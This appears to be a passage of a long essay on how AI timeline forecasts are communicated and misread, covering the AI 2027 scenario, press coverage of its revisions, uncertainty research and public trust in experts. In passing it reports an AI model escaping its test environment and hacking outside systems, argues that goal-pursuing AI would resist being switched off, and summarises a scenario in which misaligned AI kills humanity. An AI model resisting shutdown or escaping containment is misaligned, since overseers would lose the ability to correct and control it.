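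A single outcome can be evidence about a forecaster's reliability. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 50%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the second forecaster gave that outcome five times the probability (50% against 10%), so someone who had trusted them equally should favour the second by five to one. If AGI has arrived, the same person should favour the first by 1.8 to one (90% against 50%).

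### A skewed forecast

Most AI timelines have a long tail of late dates, so no single year summarises them well. The table shows an invented forecast made at the end of 2026.

| When the event happens | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 7% |
| 2028 | 12% | 19% |
| 2029 | 9% | 28% |
| 2030 | 7% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034 to 2045 | 25% | 75% |
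| After 2045, or never | 25% | 100% |

A journalist could truthfully report the same forecast by writing that 2028 is the most likely year (the mode), that the event is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2033 (the median), or that there is a one in four chance it will not happen before 2046. Readers of these three stories would probably think they came from three different forecasters. Reporting an average date would not solve this, because the forecast includes the possibility that the event never happens.

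Although 2028 is the most likely year, there is an 81% chance that it will end without the event. If it does, the forecaster has to divide the probability of each remaining year by 0.81 so that the total is 100% again. The chance of a date after 2045 rises from 25% to 31%, and the median moves from the end of 2033 to the middle of 2038. The forecaster has only ruled out two years, but a headline could report that they had delayed their prediction by four and a half years.

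Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast but considers it a better summary than "four years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five.

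The late tail of a forecast often reflects the forecaster's doubt about their own reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he puts some probability on dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

Medians can also mislead when a forecast has several stages. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for AI that fully automates coding and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at everything. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the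 median for the whole project is 11 years.

### What the authors of AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland, Larsen and Dean published on April 3, 2025, shows how readers treat a named year. Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as their best guess about superhuman AI, and also as "one of many possible futures".

In the story, AI comes close to fully automating coding at a fictional company in early 2027. It then speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent by December. In one ending, the company and the US government race ahead of China, and in 2030 AI systems that do not share human goals kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its AI. Lifland said the team included two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were.

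Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 when the team began writing to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. Alexander disclosed at launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the story was set earlier than these medians. He wrote that the team kept it in 2027 because this was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which implies roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

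A reader who opened only the AI 2027 scenario could easily miss that 2027 had been the authors' modal year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this to the introduction on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication. According to the forum post *Thoughts on AI 2027*, almost nobody associated with the scenario expected things to go as fast as it depicted. The authors could fairly call it a best guess, meaning the most likely single path, but many people would expect a best guess to be the date the authors would bet on.

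The amount of detail may also have made the authors seem more confident than they were. A story needs a specific event at each turn, even when no single option is likely. For example, the authors gave the AI systems a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled thinking that these had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A story can also be unlikely even when each of its details is likely. If a scenario depended on ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11%.

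Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the name *AI 2027* had contributed more than the team expected to readers' focus on dates. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, while others were annoyed that it was not the team's median forecast. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards the view that AGI could arrive soon.

### Revisions reported as retreats

In late December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had backed down. The Irish Examiner reprinted the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which opened by saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) presented the forecast as a deadline. The subtitle of eWeek's *How AI Progression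 May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

Inc published the most exaggerated version, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). The article opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but in the scenario humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. It says he now expects superintelligence in 2034, while TechCentral.ie gave 2030 as the new date for the "doomer scenario".

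The authors replied on January 27 with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected that some articles implied they had been confident about 2027. They also objected that articles had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the output of the new model. Several outlets had taken the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs. The post lists both men's medians for AGI over the years:

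| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that both forecasters had moved their dates later. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years, while a reader who saw "2027" replaced by "2034" would think it had moved by seven. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029. A story about a delay also leaves out that Lifland's median is about 25 years earlier than it was in 2021.

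The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not displayed its old medians or new modes prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. The correction had little visible effect on the press. In a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team said it had written to each publication's contact address and only one had replied, denying any error.

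The forecasts soon moved the other way. On April 2, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier again. Yet on October 12, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported the January revision as news, and wrongly gave 2027 and 2034 as Kokotajlo's old and new medians for AGI.

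Four weeks later, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They wrote only that this was likely, but in their title they wrote that the intelligence explosion looked like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters, too, can leave out the probability when they write a headline. On November 19, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Someone who saw only headlines that autumn could have read in October that AGI was eight years away and in November that superintelligence might be one year away.

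Readers who compare dates from different updates also need to check whether the forecasts' assumptions have changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It acknowledges that the forecasters had previously been unclear about whether to allow for government intervention, and that some had assumed there would be none. A date can therefore move earlier because a forecaster stopped allowing for possible delays, even if their view of the technology is the same.

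### Comparing the scenario with events

Comparing a scenario's pace with events is more informative than waiting to see whether the forecast year passes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the pace, counting from April 2025, that step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

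The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation had reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario had predicted this for June. The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

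By August, the authors put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They counted their China prediction as a miss because the government had not consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario described. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, although they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. AI's contribution to research speed was also well behind the scenario.

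That last measure then changed the most. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up research by an amount it reached five months later in the scenario. METR's estimate covered only one company and had a wide error range, so the result does not mean that every part of the scenario was ahead of schedule.

The authors were grading their own work and chose the measures and the method of averaging, so the exact percentages deserve caution. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who did not write *AI 2027*, relied on their August figure but also checked revenue. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. As of early December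 2026, neither assessment shows whether superintelligence will follow automated coding within a year, the scenario's boldest claim.

### Evidence from elections, weather and climate

Most research on how people read uncertainty comes from subjects where forecasts are routine. In election coverage, people often confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. If polls point to 52% of the vote for a candidate, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. Someone could mistake that figure for a landslide.

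Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, gave 4,151 Americans forecasts of a hypothetical Senate race. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw the projected vote share, and some confused the two numbers. In a separate game in which voting cost money, fewer people voted when the odds were more lopsided. Readers of AI coverage could make a similar mistake, since one article could include both METR's 50% time horizon, where 50% is a success rate on tasks, and a forecast of "a 50% chance by 2035", where it is the probability of an event.

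People can also understand a percentage but not know what it is a percentage of. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked 750 pedestrians in New York and four European cities what such a forecast means. It means that it rains on three out of ten days with similar conditions, but New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. An AI forecast is harder to explain in this way because there is no set of similar decades to count, so readers have to understand the number as a degree of belief.

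Words for probability leave even more room for interpretation than numbers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Later experiments tested how the public interprets the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed substantially from the official meanings, even when they could look up the definitions. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries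 and found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their answers closer to that range.

AI leaders often describe how likely a forecast is in words, without giving a probability. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, Amodei wrote that a comparable level would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. One reader could conclude that he had become clearly less confident, while another could see no change.

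People can misread a forecast's uncertainty even when it is drawn on a map. The US National Hurricane Center surrounds a storm's predicted path with a cone, sized so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because later days are harder to predict. In *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared five displays and found that some people who saw a cone thought the storm itself would grow. Displays with many possible paths reduced this error. But in later experiments by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), people expected more damage in a place if one of the displayed paths happened to cross it.

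People may also ignore the cone on a hurricane forecast map and follow the line in the middle. In 2004, the central line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. The landfall was inside the cone, yet it surprised many residents. A reader who sees 2027 in a title and ignores the probability of earlier or later dates makes a similar mistake.

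Even specialists misread error bars. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra et al., 2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups endorsed more than three on average. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed people the results of a treatment with either an interval for the average effect or a wider one for individual outcomes. Those who saw the narrower interval overestimated how much the treatment would help and were willing to pay more for it.

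People could misread the error range on METR's graph. The range of roughly 2 to 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 expresses uncertainty about the model's average performance. It does not mean the model reliably completes two-hour tasks and always fails 20-hour ones.

Replacing a forecast's range with a single line would remove information that can help readers. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that people who received a range of likely temperatures had better expectations about the weather than those who received a single figure. But when the range was shown as a graphic, some participants mistook its ends for the day's high and low. Clearly labelling what a range covers may therefore matter as much as how it looks.

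The confusion about what a number or range refers to probably carries over to AI, because it appears in several unrelated subjects and even among trained researchers. The size of the effects may differ, because Florida residents see many hurricane forecasts and learn within days how each turned out, while someone reading about AGI may wait decades. None of these experiments asked people to find the median of a skewed AI timeline, compared a single AGI date with a full distribution, or tested a confidence interval on a logarithmic axis like METR's.

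### When two readers imagine different events

Even a well-understood probability is of little use if readers disagree about which event it refers to. "Human-level AI by 2030" may mean to one person that a system in a laboratory can match people on intellectual tasks, and to another that most offices have replaced their staff. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: what AI can do, whether organisations use it, and whether society changes as a result. Alexander calls part of the delay between these stages a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them.

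The AI Futures Project uses narrower targets. Its automated coder only has to replace software engineers. Its AGI has to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence has to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and a typical one. In early 2026, Lifland's median forecasts for the three were about 2032, 2035 and 2036. If a journalist called all three "human-level AI", readers could think Lifland had changed his forecast twice.

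Forecasts by different people may also refer to different events. Ord's median of 2038 is for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is for AI that need only have expert-level ability at cognitive tasks, so the different definitions may explain part of the eight-year gap. Readers can also easily mistake Ord's date for reassurance. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him in August 2026.

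Ord thinks these terms can still be useful despite being vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan for the cloud from the valley, but as the mist thickens around them they cannot agree on when they entered it. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI counted as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but agrees that the question is now debatable. Disputes over a vague target are therefore most likely around the forecast date, when people want to know whether the forecaster was right.

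Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, translates Anthropic's prediction into kinds of work that AI should be able to automate, including AI research itself. If AI is obviously incapable of all of them at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. If companies keep their most powerful systems private, outsiders might still have to wait to learn whether it has.

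In estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a disaster, both the event and the probability are unclear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from about 10% to 99.99%. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean human extinction. A precise percentage can also make a guess look like a measurement. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

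### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments mostly suggest that forecasters lose little credibility when they give ranges and probabilities, but the effect depends on how they express the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from verbal statements, such as that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little. These figures described the present or the past, but people may judge predictions differently.

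*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, and when they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. A forecaster can therefore express confidence without pretending to know the outcome, for example by saying "I'm confident that the chance is about 30%".

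Some admissions of uncertainty reduce trust more than others. Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of 1,174 Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, while adding only a worst case did not. The gain from the full range disappeared when the scientists also said that unpredictable storm surges made the total effect impossible to quantify. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who have good reason to say that they cannot quantify everything. If the result carries over to AI, "probably between 2027 and 2050" would preserve trust better on its own than with "but nobody really knows" added, even though adding it may be more honest.

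Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses in a mock trial. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more believable. Similarly, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people deciding whether to salt roads trusted weather forecasts more, and made better decisions, when they received the probability of freezing along with the predicted temperature. A confident date may therefore attract attention at first but damage the forecaster's credibility more than a tentative one if it proves wrong.

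These studies assume that people receive the uncertainty along with the forecast, but many people received only the year from *AI 2027*. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without dramatic change, some people will declare the scenario discredited, along with others who warn about AI. The medians behind *AI 2027* were public from the first day, but readers who never saw them could not take the hedging into account.

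## Which experts and public figures people believe

Few people who read a forecast of AGI can check its reasoning, so they judge the person who made it. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes the same problem in science, where the public rarely sees the data and code behind a claim and has to trust methods, people or institutions. Readers may consider whether a speaker knows the subject, what they stand to gain, whether other experts agree, how their earlier predictions turned out and which political side they seem to be on.

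A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from them. Suppose an independent tester warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A warning from the tester should multiply a listener's odds that a model is dangerous by 8. If the company selling the models warns about 90% of dangerous ones and 60% of safe ones, its warning should multiply those odds by only 1.5, even if the company is sincere.

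Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. If the opinions of three independent experts each double the odds that a claim is true, together they multiply the odds by 8. If all three rely on METR's graph, the second and third opinions add very little evidence.

It takes many predictions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time will get at least three out of four predictions right about 65% of the time, but someone tossing a coin will do so 31% of the time. Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. Someone who builds language models may know little about labour markets, and an economist may not know what the latest models can do. Political loyalty is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, though it may help people find speakers who share their values.

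### Whom people trust

Americans trust companies and their leaders less than scientists, but the figures depend heavily on the question. For the largest survey, the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about AI's development and use. YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025.

Pew Research Center (2026) asks people how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the public's best interests, and surveyed 5,111 adults for its January report on scientists. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) gives Pew's November figure for technology leaders, which was the lowest for any group in that survey. *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin, reports on whether 7,066 adults agreed that scientists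 act in the public's best interests.

| Group | Share who trust them | Question | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | Make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| Federal government | 20% | Make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| International bodies | 20% | Make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| State and local government | 19% | Make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| AI companies | 15% | Make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
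| Scientists | 77% | Confidence to act in the public's interest | Pew Research Center |
| Journalists | 43% | Confidence to act in the public's interest | Pew Research Center |
| Technology leaders | 33% | Confidence to act in the public's interest | Ludwig |
| Scientists | 51% | Agree that they act in the public's interest | Mackey and colleagues |

The two figures for scientists differ by 26 points, although the questions are similar. One possible reason is that people without a strong opinion can choose a neutral answer on an agreement scale, while Pew asks them to pick a level of confidence.

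None of these questions measures whether people believe what the speakers say about AI's progress. In Anthropic's survey, 75% of respondents said AI was at least as good as people at research, but only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions. At least 60% therefore rated AI that highly without saying they trusted the companies. Anthropic is an AI company, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of companies like it. The 43% figure for independent experts is harder to interpret because respondents could have had any expert in mind.

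The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included university AI researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, but one in five respondents trusted nobody.

Americans also trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys in which Americans rated both groups from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence was less than half as large (3.65 against 3.91). AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on the item about unintended consequences. The public therefore seems to doubt AI scientists' prudence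 and motives more than their ability.

Politics affects trust in scientists much more than it affects views of AI. Walter and colleagues found that liberals' and conservatives' overall ratings differed by 0.28 points for AI science, 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science. Later surveys also show only small party differences over AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

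By contrast, 68% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans told the Wisconsin researchers that scientists act in the public's best interests. Pew found that 61% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans had confidence in journalists. Claims about AI could therefore become more partisan if people start to associate them with scientists or journalists as a group, even if neither party takes a position on AI.

Trust outside the United States seems to follow a similar order, although the evidence is older. In 2023, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents were most confident in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest, and least confident in governments and companies.

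### The main speakers and their records

Four kinds of speaker dominate the public argument about AI's pace. One prediction from each shows how a speaker's interests can shape a claim, and how hard it can be to decide whether someone was right. One prediction each is too few to establish who is most reliable, and Benjamin Todd's scoring of groups of forecasters covers many more.

Company leaders who predict rapid change can point out that they see unreleased models and internal results months before anyone else and spend billions of dollars on the assumption that progress will continue. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October, he said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

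Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and he did not limit the prediction to a few companies. He was roughly right about the most advanced users but much too early about everyone else. His company, Anthropic, sells a coding tool and needs investors, so it benefits if people expect programmers to depend on AI. Listeners could also mistake writing 90% of the code for doing 90% of a programmer's job.

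Scientists who warn of danger, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that developers cannot verify what goals AI systems acquire in training. A system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would prevent it from achieving the goal. The scientists could be right about the danger even if they are wrong about the timing, because this argument does not depend on a date.

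In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training radiologists and employing them to read scans. In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He made a mistake similar to one common among non-specialists by predicting what would happen to a profession from progress on one of its tasks.

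Hinton worked part-time for Google when he made that prediction. He left in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers, which makes a financial motive for his warnings less likely. Campaigners who spread such warnings, however, have funding to protect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with existential risk. The campaign group ControlAI now sponsors online creators, and one episode it sponsored of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million views. Viewers who already trust a presenter may give little thought to the sponsor.

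The best-known sceptic is Gary Marcus, who argues that impressive results on narrow tests don't show that AI is reliable or generally intelligent. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he warns against assuming that exponential growth will continue, giving the example of a baby that doubles its weight in four months but won't weigh a trillion pounds by college. He expects energy, chips or problems without checkable answers to slow AI down eventually.

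In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Read as a forecast that AI built on deep learning would stall, the essay has proved wrong. METR's estimated time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 hours for the best public models in November 2026, a 600-fold increase. Marcus says the essay was about the limits of making models larger, and that much of the recent progress came from adding symbolic tools, such as code interpreters. He may be partly right about the cause, but anyone who relied on the title to predict AI's abilities would have badly underestimated them.

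Marcus has long advocated combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and he describes recent AI systems as another vindication of that approach. He therefore has a professional interest in how people explain AI's progress, and a financial one because he sells books and a newsletter. He has called for stricter regulation of AI companies, so his scepticism does not make him their ally.

Economists who expect AI to affect the economy slowly stress that a technology raises output only when firms use it, which often requires them to reorganise their work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around individual motors instead of a central steam engine. An economist can therefore accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect modest economic growth.

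In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that 4.6% by average cost savings of about 14.4% on those tasks gives 0.66%.

The prediction runs to 2034, so it can't be checked yet, but its inputs already look dated. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision and the savings from experiments with early AI tools. Both predate agents that can complete tasks that take people hours or days. If the share of tasks and the savings on each were both twice as large, the gain would be four times as large, or about 2.6%. Acemoglu has no AI product to sell, but he has long argued that technology companies put too much effort into automation,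 and a small productivity gain supports that view.

### Are company warnings marketing?

Many people suspect company leaders of exaggerating AI's dangers as well as its benefits. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

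A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Restricting access can make the product more desirable and the company look responsible, and strict safety rules may hurt smaller competitors more than the company itself. Fast Company Middle East notes that AI companies seem to remind customers of the technology's dangers with every launch, and calls this partly a "responsibility flex".

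Altman's accusation has its own weaknesses. He runs a competing company, OpenAI, which soon restricted access to a new security tool too. Either OpenAI also saw a real danger or it was using the tactic Altman had criticised. In February 2015, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI model to advertise then, although he co-founded OpenAI ten months later.

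Defenders of the warnings can also argue that the companies issuing them have something to lose. Withholding a model means losing sales, and frightening the public invites regulation. Axios cites surveys in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 22% of Generation Z were excited. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. If the warnings are meant to win over consumers, they seem to be failing. But they could still be marketing to large businesses and investors, who may care less about public opinion than about having the most capable model.

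A warning can be both sincere and commercially useful, so people can't judge whether it is true from the speaker's motive. An outside test is more informative. After METR tested Mythos in May 2026, Marcus argued there was no need to panic, but he did not doubt that the model could solve nearly all of METR's tasks at the 50% level. The result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, though it did not show how much harm a wider release would have caused.

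The best evidence on how audiences respond to such warnings comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages as they listened. The first version of a message about catastrophic risks argued that people should worry because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

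For the second round, the consultancy replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. A documented event may persuade people who would not believe a chief executive's warning.

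This is weak evidence of the effect's size because Engagious does not say how many people took part and changed other parts of the message between rounds, including an argument about AI's effect on people and an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants were also unconvinced by an optimistic script about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy, so they doubted AI's promised benefits as well as its dangers.

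A 1966 experiment helps explain why company leaders' warnings divide audiences. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was much more persuasive when arguing for stronger courts, which was against his own interest, than when arguing for weaker ones. A chief executive who warns about the company's own product can gain credibility in the same way, but only with listeners who think the warning is bad for business.

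### Experiments on the messenger

Experts strongly influence how the public sees AI's risks, according to work cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Experiments suggest that this influence depends on which sources people compare and how long afterwards they give their opinion.

In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students believed the article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others believed the same text was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted source changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Students seem to have remembered the argument without connecting it to its source. If this applies to AI, a claim from a distrusted company leader could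 become more persuasive over time.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that AI harms it, or no message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

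| Message | Change from a scientist | Change from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, the content of the message had a large effect, but who delivered it made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes they measured, only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge depended on the messenger. With so many comparisons, that one difference could easily be due to chance.

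Despite this result, people may still consider who is speaking. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Comparing an AI company with an independent scientist, or politicians from opposing parties, might produce a larger difference. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after participants read a single message that nobody contradicted.

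People may also decide who counts as an expert by whether they like the conclusion. In a 2011 experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the impressive credentials of a fictional climate scientist and a passage from the scientist's book that described the risk of climate change as either high or low. Participants were far more likely to consider the scientist an expert when the passage matched the view usually held by people who shared their cultural values. The effect may be weaker for AI so far, since views of it are less partisan than those of climate change. But someone who wants AI to fail, or hopes to profit from it, may choose experts in the same way.

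### When experts disagree in public

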